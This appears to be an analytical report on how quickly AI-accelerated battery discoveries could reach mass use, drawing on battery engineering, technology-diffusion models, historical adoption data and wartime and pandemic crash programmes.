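# How Quickly Could AI-Driven Breakthroughs Reach Markets? Batteries as a Test Case

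## What has to happen between a laboratory discovery and a changed industry?

Lithium-ion batteries power phones, laptops and electric cars. Their basic unit is the cell, and a car's battery pack holds hundreds or thousands. In *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* (2023), the industry battery specialists Frith, Lacey and Ulissi put the best mass-produced cells at 270 watt-hours per kilogram or slightly more. If an AI system found a design that stored two or three times as much energy per kilogram, when would people be using it, and when would it change the car industry, the power grid or aviation?

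Some forecasters assume that advanced AI will quickly produce new technologies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AI systems to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, finds very capable AI plausible but argues that people have thought hard about how capable it might be and hardly at all about how difficult any particular technology is to build. Batteries are a useful test because a better battery is a much smaller advance than such a spacecraft, and there is already a record of many companies trying to bring one to market.

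### Three claims that forecasters run together

The expectation contains three claims: that AI speeds up discovery, that discoveries reach the market sooner, and that the whole economy grows faster. Any one of them can be true while the others are false, though they are easy to confuse.

The cell maker SES AI writes in *The A-Sample* that the path from first research to the start of production can take more than ten years, with research taking at least five of them. Assuming ten years in total and five for research, using AI to cut the research to six months would make discovery ten times faster. The cell would still take five and a half years to reach production, which is less than twice as fast as before.

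The wider economy would hardly register the difference, at least directly. World demand for batteries in 2023 was just over one terawatt-hour, according to Malik, Bertens and colleagues (2024), in *A strategic approach to evaluating battery innovation investments*. At about $100 per kilowatt-hour, roughly the price of a cell in 2021, that comes to some $100 billion, or a thousandth of world output. A new cell that doubled the value of every battery sold would add another thousandth, once. (This leaves out whatever better batteries make possible in other industries, which could be worth a good deal more.)

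More inventions also do not guarantee more products in use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks 640 energy technologies. Its *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) counts about 115 that are on sale but that hardly anyone has taken up, almost 80 of which had already been available for more than five years. About half of the 115 concern hydrogen, carbon capture or buildings, where buyers have little reason to switch. The figure shows that a technology can work and be on sale without changing an industry, but it is a poor guide to how a good new cell would fare, because batteries have done far better.

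The claim about growth could also be true even if the claim about discovery is false. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year using American production methods from 2017, with no new technology. The growth would come from factories that build their own robot workers. Someone could accept this calculation and still doubt that AI will soon triple the energy in a battery, or the reverse.

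### How a cell works

Argonne National Laboratory's *Science 101* describes the four main parts of a lithium-ion cell: a cathode (the positive electrode), an anode (the negative electrode), a separator that keeps the two from touching, and an electrolyte, usually a liquid, that fills the space between them. Both electrodes can store lithium. When the cell is in use, lithium ions, which are lithium atoms missing one electron, move through the electrolyte from the anode to the cathode. The electrolyte blocks electrons, so they travel through the outside circuit, which includes the phone or motor, and this flow is the current. Charging sends the ions and electrons back the other way.

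Energy density is the energy a cell stores per unit of weight (watt-hours per kilogram) or of volume (watt-hours per litre). It is hard to raise because, as Malik and colleagues point out, every stored electron needs at least one lithium atom and a place for it in each electrode, and this material adds weight. The usual anode is graphite, which needs six carbon atoms to hold one lithium ion. Replacing the graphite with pure lithium metal raises the anode's capacity about tenfold, according to Pasternack's *Can QuantumScape and Factorial Energy mass-produce solid-state batteries?* (2026).

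The cell as a whole gains much less than that, because the cathode is unchanged and the parts that store no energy (metal foils, separator, electrolyte, casing) can make up half the cell's weight or more. The California Energy Commission (2025), which funded a production line for the start-up Cuberg, says the company's lithium-metal cells hold 50% more energy than ordinary lithium-ion cells. Developers claim roughly similar gains for the solid-state cells now in testing, which replace most or all of the liquid electrolyte with a solid. So the battery in the opening question is a bigger discovery than the ones companies are struggling to manufacture today, and tripling a cell's energy would probably require a new cathode as well as a new anode.

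Cycle life is the number of charges and discharges a cell survives before its capacity falls below a set share of the original. IEEE's *Lithium-ion Batteries* names two of the main causes of this loss as the growth of a film on the anode, which traps lithium, and the cracking of cathode particles. Cells also age while the car is parked, so engineers specify a calendar life in years as well as a cycle life.

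### Why one good number is not enough

Malik and colleagues group the requirements for a battery into energy, power, safety, lifetime and cost. For an electric car, the energy required depends on the desired range, the power largely on the charging time, and the lifetime on the warranty. The battery must also be safe in a crash. It is the most expensive part of the car, so its cost determines whether the car can compete with a petrol one.

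These requirements conflict, and carmakers plan for the trade-offs. The United States Advanced Battery Consortium (USABC) publishes goals for a high-energy car cell. Its goals for a standard car cell require less energy and more endurance, and its goals for a cell made from abundant materials require even less energy and even more endurance. The figures describe the cell at the end of its life, after it has faded.

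| Goal at end of life | High-energy cell | Standard cell | Abundant-materials cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy by weight (Wh/kg) | 450 | 300 | 220 |
| Energy by volume (Wh/L) | 850 | 700 | 500 |
| Cycle life | 750 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of cycles with fast charging | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Calendar life (years) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Cost ($/kWh) | 60 | 60 | 50 |

Energy by weight is twice as high in the left-hand column as in the right, and the required cycle life is less than half as long. The shorter cycle life is reasonable because a car with a longer range needs fewer charges to cover the same distance. At 600 kilometres a charge, 750 full cycles come to 450,000 kilometres. Carmakers still require the battery to last fifteen years, and they allow only $10 more per kilowatt-hour for twice the energy. A laboratory cell that reached 600 watt-hours per kilogram but died after 100 cycles would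 be an interesting result, but a carmaker could not sell it.

Carmakers have sometimes chosen batteries that store less energy. Cells with a lithium iron phosphate cathode store about 160 watt-hours per kilogram, roughly 60% as much as the best nickel-based cells, but the Chinese manufacturer BYD moved all its passenger electric cars to them. They are cheap and resist overheating, which lets engineers pack large cells tightly together. Frith and colleagues estimate that such a pack keeps 64% of its cells' energy per litre, against 35–40% for a standard pack. BYD achieved this by redesigning the pack, with no new chemistry. The French company Bolloré put lithium-metal cells with a polymer electrolyte into car-sharing fleets on three continents, but these cells work only at 50 to 80 °C and never reached the mass market for passenger cars.

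### The stages from material to mass use

A new cell has to get through roughly nine stages, and each settles a different doubt.

| Stage | What it must prove |
|---|---|
| Candidate material | The material stores lithium or carries ions as theory predicts |
| Working laboratory cell | It does so inside a cell, through repeated charging |
| Full-size prototype | The performance survives at the size and proportions of a real product |
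| Life and safety testing | The cell lasts for years and stays safe when old, hot or damaged |
| Pilot line | Machines can make thousands of nearly identical cells with few rejects |
| Qualification | The cell and the process that makes it pass the customer's own tests |
| Factory | Mass production is possible at a price buyers will pay |
| Market introduction | The product goes on sale |
| Widespread commercialisation | The number in use reaches 20% of its eventual peak |

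The stages overlap more than they appear to in a table. Safety testing continues through all the middle stages, and carmakers start testing samples long before there is a factory.

Most announced breakthroughs belong to the top two rows. The typical laboratory cell is a coin cell, about the size of a watch battery, with a capacity of 1 to 10 thousandths of an ampere-hour. Frith and colleagues compare it with a cell from Volkswagen's ID.3 electric car, which holds 78 ampere-hours. The coin cell's surplus materials are a bigger problem than its size. Its anode has more than ten times as much lithium as the cathode can use, while the car cell has a surplus of only 4%. It also has around thirty times as much electrolyte for its capacity as the car cell. If side reactions consume some of the lithium or electrolyte at every charge, the coin cell can keep performing well by drawing on this surplus.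 The car cell has almost no surplus, so a chemistry that looks durable in a coin cell can fail quickly in a car.

Experienced buyers have misjudged that gap. General Motors was close to investing in the start-up Envia when it found it could not reproduce Envia's results, and Envia collapsed. Dyson bought the solid-state start-up Sakti3 for $90 million in 2015 and wrote the investment off three years later. Pasternack describes a more recent case, in which the Finnish start-up Donut Lab announced a solid-state cell with about double the usual energy density. In June 2026 outside experts presented evidence that it was a lithium-ion cell with liquid inside. Tim Holme, chief technology officer of the solid-state battery company QuantumScape, told Pasternack that a headline claiming a battery breakthrough appears roughly once a week, and that "approximately zero of those have come true". Holme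 has a rival product to sell, but the record mostly supports his remark.

Argonne National Laboratory describes a pilot line as "past the lab, but not yet a factory". It has automated tools, dry rooms and quality checks, and it makes thousands of cells. Cuberg's pilot line was meant to make up to 55 kilowatt-hours of cells a month, enough for six or seven large car packs a year. A modern battery factory makes around 50 gigawatt-hours a year, about 75,000 times as much. Materials also behave differently in bulk. PNNL (2023), a US national laboratory, compares the job to making a million cookies from a recipe for a dozen, with every batch mixed and baked to exactly the same standard.

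Outsiders tend not to know about qualification, the stage in which a supplier shows a carmaker that its cells are good enough to use. Under the German car industry's guidelines, the supplier works through four rounds of samples. The A-sample must be safe, functional and of the final size, though it may still fall short on lifetime. The design is fixed with the B-sample, and the supplier must then show that it can manufacture it. C-samples come from series production, and D-samples from production at full scale. The number of cells under test grows from hundreds to tens of thousands, because the carmaker expects fewer than ten defective cells in a million. In packs of 1,000 cells, ten defects per million would still put a bad cell in one car out of every hundred.

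Mistakes become more expensive as a battery moves from the laboratory towards production. Frith and colleagues estimate a minimum of $10,000 to $100,000 for a project at the earliest stage, and $1 billion to $10 billion to reach vehicle production from a plant making 4 to 20 gigawatt-hours a year. Companies that move slowly through the middle stages are often sensibly cautious about that final expense. But delay is also risky, because the older technology keeps improving. A new cell that is cheaper than its rival when investors approve it can be more expensive by the time the factory opens.

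Development also continues after a product goes on sale. The IEA observes that costs fall fastest at this stage, as manufacturers learn from producing at volume and from their customers. Lithium-ion cells continued to store more energy, charge faster and become safer long after their launch. Progress between stages is slow across the energy sector. Only 3% of the technologies the agency tracks moved up two steps in maturity in five years.

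### What kind of AI?

How much of this process AI could shorten depends on what the AI can do. The usual label, artificial general intelligence (AGI), doesn't help much because people use it for very different things. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived, or be about to arrive, with its Astra model. The heads of Nvidia and OpenAI's president said much the same that month, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement came with a definition or a test.

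Cotra described the resulting confusion in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. On a panel of about ten people, seven expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030, but eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra pressed them, some retreated to the view that AGI had more or less arrived already.

Binder defines AGI more firmly, as AI that can do the work humans can do "at a competitive cost". A battery company could test this for cognitive work by asking whether it can give the AI a problem as it would a good chemist or engineer, expect a competent result, and pay no more for it. AGI in this sense covers only thinking. It doesn't specify whether people or machines mix the powders and run the coating equipment, and for batteries that matters enough to separate three levels of AI.

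The lowest level is research tools like today's, which are already strong. Binder notes that AI systems produce original mathematical proofs and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. In a battery laboratory, such tools can suggest materials, run simulations and analyse data, while people set the goals and decide what to build.

The next stage is abundant AI researchers without robots. Cotra expects that, probably in the early 2030s, AI systems will beat the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer. A company could run many copies at once. They could design a cell, plan every experiment and read every result within minutes, but human technicians and existing machines would still have to make, charge and discharge the cells.

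At the highest level, AI also runs robots and factories. Cotra thinks this might follow within a year or a couple of years, as the AI systems use human labour to build machines they can control. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since remote jobs include real-time control and spatial reasoning. Even if that is right, the robots have to be built first. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that anyone can copy software, but each robot has to be made in a factory. Binder's own model allows for this delay. In it, the economy's total output would still take several years to double for the first time if AGI arrived today.

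## How fast have new technologies been developed and adopted, and what made the fast ones fast?

We can judge forecasts that AI will soon take new technologies from the laboratory to mass use in a year or two by comparing them with how long past technologies took. A few wartime and emergency programmes were much faster than most, and what their organisers did differently is a good guide to which delays AI could remove.

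### How a product spreads

After market introduction, the share of potential users who have a product usually follows an S-curve: it rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Economists often draw this with the logistic function, which Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, set out in roughly this form:

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Y(t) is the share of users at time t, K is the final share, b sets the speed of adoption, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. One example is hybrid corn seed, whose spread across American farmland the economist Zvi Griliches charted in 1957. On this curve, a product that everyone eventually adopts takes slightly longer to go from 1% to 10% of users than from 10% to 50%, so it can look like a failure for years.

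The logistic curve describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. The marketing scholar Frank Bass offered an explanation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on the sales of eleven products. Some people, the innovators, buy for their own reasons. Others, the imitators, buy because they have seen other people with the product. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, give a year-by-year version:

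new buyers this year = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

M is the number of people who will eventually buy and N is the number who already have, so M − N people have yet to buy. The first bracket is the chance that each of them will buy this year. It has a fixed part, p, and a part that grows as more people buy, at a rate set by q.

Lilien and colleagues apply the model to a room-temperature control unit with 16 million eventual buyers, p = 0.1 and q = 0.41. Working through the equation gives these figures:

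| Year | Share who already own it | Chance that a remaining buyer buys | New buyers (millions) | Total by year's end (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 10% | 14% | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 23% | 19% | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 38% | 25% | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 53% | 32% | 2.4 | 10.9 |

Sales peak in the fourth year, then fall because too few people are left to persuade. The product passes 20% of its eventual total in the second year. If p were 0.01 and everything else stayed the same, it would pass 20% only in the seventh year and sales would peak in the eleventh, because there would be fewer early buyers for others to copy.

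The model is a limited guide to batteries because it suits products without close competitors, and a new cell has to compete with existing ones. The basic version leaves out price. Lilien and colleagues also warn that forecasters usually take p and q from products that succeeded, which makes forecasts for new products too optimistic.

### Thirteen technologies that succeeded

The most useful baseline for a battery is *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018), which traces thirteen technologies from invention through market introduction to widespread commercialisation. Invention usually means the first laboratory test of a working prototype, and widespread commercialisation means reaching 20% of peak use or, for power plants, 20% of peak generating capacity.

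| Technology and market | Invention | Market introduction | 20% of peak | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television (world) | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machines and cards (UK) | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LED lights (UK) | 1992 | 2002 | not reached by 2016 | 24 so far |
| Video recorder (UK) | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery (world) | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Mobile phone (US) | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
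| Compact fluorescent bulb (UK) | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
| Nuclear power (France) | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television (US) | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine (UK) | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power (Germany) | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car (US) | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The median time from invention to the 20% mark is 32 years, with a range from 20 to 69. The median for each phase, from invention to market introduction and from introduction to the 20% mark, is 18 years. (The medians of two phases don't have to add up to the median of the whole.) So even if AI had eliminated the development phase, a typical technology from this list would still have needed 18 years to become common.

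The nine consumer and end-use products took a median of 27 years, against 43 for the four ways of generating electricity. Gross and colleagues don't claim to know why, but one possible reason is that power stations last for decades, so their owners rarely replace them. Among the nine products, the five that replaced something people already used took 27 years, and the four that had to create a new market took 35.5. A better battery would be a replacement, so it belongs in the faster group, though both groups are small.

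Regulation explains much of the gas turbine's unusual row in the table. A European restriction held back gas-fired power stations from 1975 to 1990. After it ended and Britain opened its electricity market to competition, gas turbines took only five years to reach the 20% mark.

The selection of technologies matters more than the exact median. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose successes, partly because good data exist for them, so the 32-year figure covers only technologies that succeeded. Someone with a promising new battery cell doesn't yet know whether it will succeed. Researchers can't simply include failures in the average, because failed technologies have no completion date.

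The dates also depend on the choice of peak. Many of the thirteen products were still spreading, and for those the study treats the current number in use as the peak. This makes recent products look faster than they will turn out to be. If 100 million units are in use today, the 20% threshold is 20 million, which the product may have passed years ago. If the number in use later grows to 300 million, the threshold rises to 60 million and the date moves later. LED lights, which made up 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016, hadn't reached even the provisional threshold, but the study still counts their 24 years towards the median. Without them, the median would be 35.5 years.

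The same definition makes the car look slow, because growth in population and incomes kept raising the peak. Americans had 53 million household vehicles in 1954, a fifth of the 258 million they had in 2014. But 53 million was already about one for every three people, and few people would still have called the car a new technology.

### Newer technologies arrive sooner

Most of the rows above follow a technology in one leading country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Records often don't show when a country first adopted a technology, so they inferred the date from later use, which climbs steeply just after adoption and then flattens. In their 2008 version, the average was 47 years, and half the countries took around a century to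 adopt steamships and railways but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. The lag was an average of 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, a trend that began long before computers.

Fink and colleagues updated the work with 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, falling from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 for those from after 2000. The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with their detailed estimates, in which the only two technologies invented after 2000, the 3G and 4G mobile networks, have lags of seven and two years. The shortest lags all belong to digital networks, and the data for mobile networks count everyone living within range of a signal, whether or not they have a phone. Solar power took 56 years, electric cars 37 and wind power 23, though the study dates all three as post-war inventions.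 The average has fallen partly because more of the recent technologies are digital, so the trend may not hold for a battery invented in 2027.

But some hardware has spread quickly. The oxygen furnace for making steel, which the study dates to 1950, had a lag of 14 years, as short as the personal computer's. It gave steelmakers a better way to make a product they already sold. A new battery cell that fits into existing cars would have the same advantage.

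### Steam engines and electric motors

A technology can exist for decades before it makes much economic difference. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimates that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its largest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's invention. Steam realised its potential only after 1850, with high-pressure engines.

Electric motors spread through factories faster, but still slowly. They began driving factory machinery in the early 1880s, but by 1900 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* By 1930 electricity provided 80% of manufacturing power, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

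The delay had a lot to do with factory layout. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned a shaft running the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor left the factory much the same. The bigger gain came from giving every machine its own motor, a change that Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places between 1880 and 1930. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, but this often required a new building. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that the resulting jump in manufacturing productivity came only after the First World War. The North Carolina evidence in *Gains from factory electrification* also points to two causes of delay outside factory owners' control, power transmission and finance.

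For batteries, this suggests that the uses adopted fastest may not be the most important ones. Putting a better cell into an existing car is like replacing a factory's steam engine with one big electric motor. Designing a new kind of aircraft around the cell could bring a larger gain but would take longer.

### Are slow transitions inevitable?

Energy researchers disagree about how far to generalise from the slow cases. Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, lists ten transitions that took between one and sixteen years and together affected almost a billion people. In one, the Canadian province of Ontario cut coal from 25% of its market to nothing. In the other nine, a technology or fuel grew from 1% to 25% of its market. China's programme for better cooking stoves took eight years and installed 185 million stoves by 1998. Indonesia took three years to move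 households from kerosene to bottled gas, by giving them a free stove and first cylinder while cutting the kerosene subsidy. France took eleven years to adopt nuclear power. Sovacool accepts that many other transitions are slow, and argues that the measured speed depends heavily on what people count and when they start counting.

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, respond that measurements of the fast cases start too late and stop too early. They also object that a technology's share of new sales can be much higher than its share of what is in use. In Brazil, cars that run on either petrol or ethanol made up 90% of new sales in 2009, but only 40% of registered cars a year later. Another objection is to the use of a 25% threshold where older studies used 50%, which they say halves the apparent time.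 That seems overstated, because on the logistic curve they use themselves, going from 1% to 25% takes about three quarters as long as going from 1% to 50%.

Their best objection concerns the years before a technology reaches 1%. They call this early period of experiment and small sales the formative phase, and cite a study of 16 energy technologies in which it lasted an average of 22 years, from first sales to adoption by 2.5% of potential users. (That is longer than the 18 years Gross and colleagues found for reaching 20% of the peak, so these averages depend heavily on which technologies researchers choose and when they start counting.) Most of the fast countries adopted something that other countries had already spent years improving, as France did with the nuclear reactor.

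Grubler and colleagues agree that a proven technology can spread quickly when it fits existing infrastructure. In both the United States and the Soviet Union, diesel and electric locomotives took 12 or 13 years to go from 10% to 90% of rail traffic, since they ran on existing tracks. Building the railway networks had taken 37 to 54 years. The similarity between the two countries suggests that the technology mattered more than the economic system. Studies of industrial innovations also found that adoption was faster when the upfront cost was low and the expected profit was high. In one set of twelve innovations, doubling the upfront cost slowed adoption unless the profit was 2.3 times as high.

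A reply to the critics, *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions* (2016), calls for more attention to cases where falling costs or better technology speed up adoption. *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions* (Sovacool, Geels and colleagues, 2025) takes it as given that several low-carbon transitions are accelerating. *Historical energy transitions*, which looks further back, found none that took less than thirty years, even within a single sector. For a new battery cell, the disagreement is mostly about the period after it has proved itself, and neither side offers much reason to think that it could skip the formative phase.

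### Why generative AI spread so fast

Generative AI, which writes text and code or makes images on request, has spread much faster than anything in the table of thirteen technologies. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that it had more than 800 million weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023. In its DevDay 2026 Recap, from September 2026, OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users across its products, equal to about 20% of the number of people online, roughly six billion. Unless OpenAI's products end up with more users than there are people online now, they have already reached 20% of their eventual users, the mark that Gross and colleagues use. That took less than four years from ChatGPT's release, while the quickest consumer product in their study, the video recorder, took eight years from market introduction.

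ChatGPT's users didn't have to buy new equipment because they already had a phone or computer and an internet connection. Its figures leave out the decades those took to spread. OpenAI needed new hardware, but it could put it in data centres and share each chip among many users. Each electric car needs its own battery. Giving 1.2 billion people a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery each would take 72 terawatt-hours of cells, about seventy years of world demand at the 2023 rate.

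The number of weekly users also doesn't show how much a technology has changed the way people work. A company whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails has adopted AI, but it may not have reorganised any of its work, just as a steam-age factory could install its first electric motors without changing how it operated. ChatGPT's rapid spread is good evidence that AI tools could reach every battery laboratory quickly, but it provides very little evidence about how quickly the resulting batteries would reach customers.

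### Programmes that compressed decades

Grubler and colleagues make an exception to their rule about slow beginnings for nuclear power plants, jet aircraft and fluid catalytic cracking (a way of refining oil), which all had relatively short formative phases. They link this to the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and companies shared their intellectual property. Three crash programmes, each of which started from research that others had already done, show in more detail how governments and companies saved time.

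| Programme | Earlier research | Programme begins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass production of penicillin | Discovery in 1928, successful tests in mice in 1940 | 1941 | Supplies for the Normandy landings in June 1944 |
| Manhattan Project (atomic bomb) | Discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 | 1942 | First test in July 1945 |
| COVID-19 vaccines using messenger RNA | Tests of messenger RNA in mice in 1990, work on related coronaviruses in the 2010s | January 2020 | First authorisation in December 2020 |

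**Penicillin.** Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but for a decade hardly anyone tried to make a medicine from it. Howard Florey's team at Oxford then purified enough to cure infected mice. Their first patient, a policeman, began to recover in February 1941 but died after the supply ran out. By then the drug clearly worked, and the problem was making enough of it.

Florey took the mould to the United States that summer. Scientists at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found a better food for it and later a strain that produced more penicillin, while companies learned to grow it in deep tanks instead of shallow containers. The government had rival companies exchange results, helped to pay for plants and took most of the output for the armed forces. Pfizer converted an old ice factory in Brooklyn in about half a year. American output rose roughly eightyfold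 between 1943 and 1944, and fourfold again in 1945. Chemists in Britain and America also tried to make penicillin without the mould, in case that proved quicker, but nobody achieved a practical synthesis until 1957, so the soldiers' penicillin came from the mould.

**The Manhattan Project.** In 1942 nobody knew the best way to obtain material for an atomic bomb, so the project's leaders pursued three methods of enriching uranium on an industrial scale, as well as reactors to make plutonium. They also began building plants without waiting for pilot results. Work on the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, began in March 1943, eight months before the pilot reactor in Tennessee first ran. Construction of one uranium plant began before engineers had a working version of the porous barrier its process depended on.

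Some of these bets failed. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium wouldn't work in the simpler of their two bomb designs. The laboratory could switch to the other design without starting again because a group there was already working on it. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed around 125,000 people at its peak.

The atomic bomb is weaker evidence about adoption, because it had a single customer, who wanted a handful of units at almost any price. Nuclear electricity had to compete with coal and oil, and France, one of the keenest adopters, did not reach 20% of its peak nuclear capacity until 1980.

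**COVID-19 vaccines.** Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and within days Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. They could do this because researchers had spent years learning how to deliver messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein, into human cells. Others had worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The mumps vaccine, usually cited as the fastest until then, had taken about four years.

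Almost all of those eleven months came after the design was finished. Companies overlapped stages of testing normally run one after another, and they manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme, backed six candidates, two of which had American authorisation by the end of the year. In July the government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Regulators examined data as it arrived, and the American regulator accepted about two months of safety follow-up for an emergency authorisation, less than a normal approval would have required. The large trials also finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within a few months.

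Adoption was also quick. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose. Governments bought the vaccines and gave them away, and most recipients only had to make an appointment.

These programmes are famous because they worked, so this sample has the same bias as the thirteen technologies. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped that an HIV vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later, despite a great deal of spending, no regulator had approved one. Money and urgency speed up a programme when researchers already have something that works, or very nearly does, but they are much less reliable when an essential discovery is missing.

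### What AI could add

AI can help most with that missing discovery. Crash programmes had to rely on research that had already been done. AI could help do this kind of research, at least where it consists of thinking, calculation and analysis. It could also improve each of the other methods, but most of them depend on somebody agreeing to spend money or accept a risk.

| Method | What AI could supply | What people still have to provide |
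|---|---|---|
| Parallel attempts | More designs, and better guesses about which ones deserve a trial | Money for the attempts that fail |
| Building factories before results are in | Plant designs, and forecasts of what might go wrong | Investors or a government willing to lose the factory |
| Guaranteed purchase | Estimates of how much to buy and at what price | A buyer who commits in advance |
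| Faster approval | Immediate analysis of test data, and complete paperwork | A regulator or customer who accepts less evidence |
| Sharing between rivals | Quick use of everything that they share | Companies or a government that agree to it |

Financial risk is a serious obstacle for batteries. A carmaker or investor who orders a full-size factory before the cell has passed its tests risks billions of dollars, and could usually keep buying cells that already work instead. AI could make the investment more attractive by raising the chance that the cell succeeds, and good enough forecasts might persuade some investors to build earlier. A government could also take on much of the risk by promising to buy the first few gigawatt-hours. In the Bass model, this would have the same effect as a higher p, because it would supply early buyers whom others could copy.

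Approval is harder to speed up. Most of the tests a battery has to pass are the carmaker's own, and the carmaker pays if the cells fail under warranty. Regulators could accept two months of follow-up for a Covid-19 vaccine because thousands of people were dying every day. A carmaker that already has a good cell in production has no comparable reason to accept two months of ageing data for a part that should last fifteen years.

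## Why did the lithium-ion battery take decades, and how close are its successors?

The lithium-ion cell that carmakers already use itself took decades to reach them in large numbers. M. Stanley Whittingham demonstrated a working rechargeable lithium cell in 1976, Sony began selling a lithium-ion cell in 1991, and electric cars did not sell in large numbers until the 2010s. (Gross and colleagues count from a later step, in 1979, so their table shows twelve years to market introduction rather than fifteen.) The early years were spent working out the missing science, the next few turning a working cell into a product, and the last twenty mostly lowering the price.

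### From a fire hazard to a camcorder

Lithium appealed to battery researchers because it is the lightest metal and gives up electrons very readily, so a lithium cell can be light and have a high voltage. But lithium also reacts with water, which ruled out the water-based electrolytes of older batteries. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019*, doctoral student William Harris identified the solvent propylene carbonate as a promising alternative in 1958.

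The next problem was the cathode, which had to take in and release lithium ions many times without falling apart. Whittingham, at Exxon, chose titanium disulphide, whose atoms form stacked layers with gaps just big enough for lithium. The 1976 cell paired this cathode with a lithium metal anode and produced 2.5 volts. In one test the material went through 1,100 gentle cycles with little loss, and Exxon later built cells of up to 45 watt-hours, about as much as a laptop battery holds.

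The anode then failed because lithium settled back onto the metal unevenly each time the cell charged, forming thin spikes called dendrites. Some grew across the cell and touched the other electrode, causing a short circuit that could start a fire. Exxon's researchers couldn't solve this problem, and commercial development mostly stopped.

John Goodenough's group at Oxford made the next advance in 1979 and 1980 with a cobalt oxide cathode. It had similar layers but a much higher voltage, at least 4 volts against lithium. Designers could now accept a small loss of voltage and replace the lithium metal with a safer anode. Graphite was the obvious candidate because lithium ions also fit between its layers, but the electrolyte's molecules slid in with the ions and peeled the graphite apart.

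Akira Yoshino's group at Japan's Asahi Kasei avoided this problem in 1985 by using petroleum coke, a cheap carbon whose disordered regions seem to protect the ordered ones. To test safety, Yoshino built a rig that dropped a weight on the cells by remote control. The cells with coke anodes did not burn or explode, while those with lithium metal anodes reacted violently.

Sony's 1991 cell combined a coke anode with Goodenough's cathode and, Pasternack notes, went into the Handycam camcorder. It stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram and 200 per litre. Around the same time, researchers found that graphite anodes work after all if the electrolyte contains ethylene carbonate, which forms a protective film on the anode. Graphite cells soon reached about 400 watt-hours per litre, double Sony's first cell.

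The delay until 1985 was scientific, and the six years between Yoshino's anode and the first commercial sales went on development and manufacturing. Some of the scientific delay looks avoidable. Ethylene carbonate was a known chemical, but battery researchers had generally disregarded it because of its high melting point, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. A systematic search through known solvents, which AI tools could now make much easier, might have found it years earlier. Researchers would still have had to run physical safety tests, such as dropping weights on the cells.

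### Why cars and grids had to wait

For twenty years, lithium-ion cells were sold mostly for portable electronics such as camcorders, which needed so little energy that buyers hardly noticed the cost per watt-hour. Battery packs cost an average of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010, according to McKerracher, head of clean transport at the research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF). At that price, the 10 watt-hours in a phone would cost about $15 and the 60 kilowatt-hours in a car about $88,000. Electronics buyers paid for the production experience that later made car batteries affordable.

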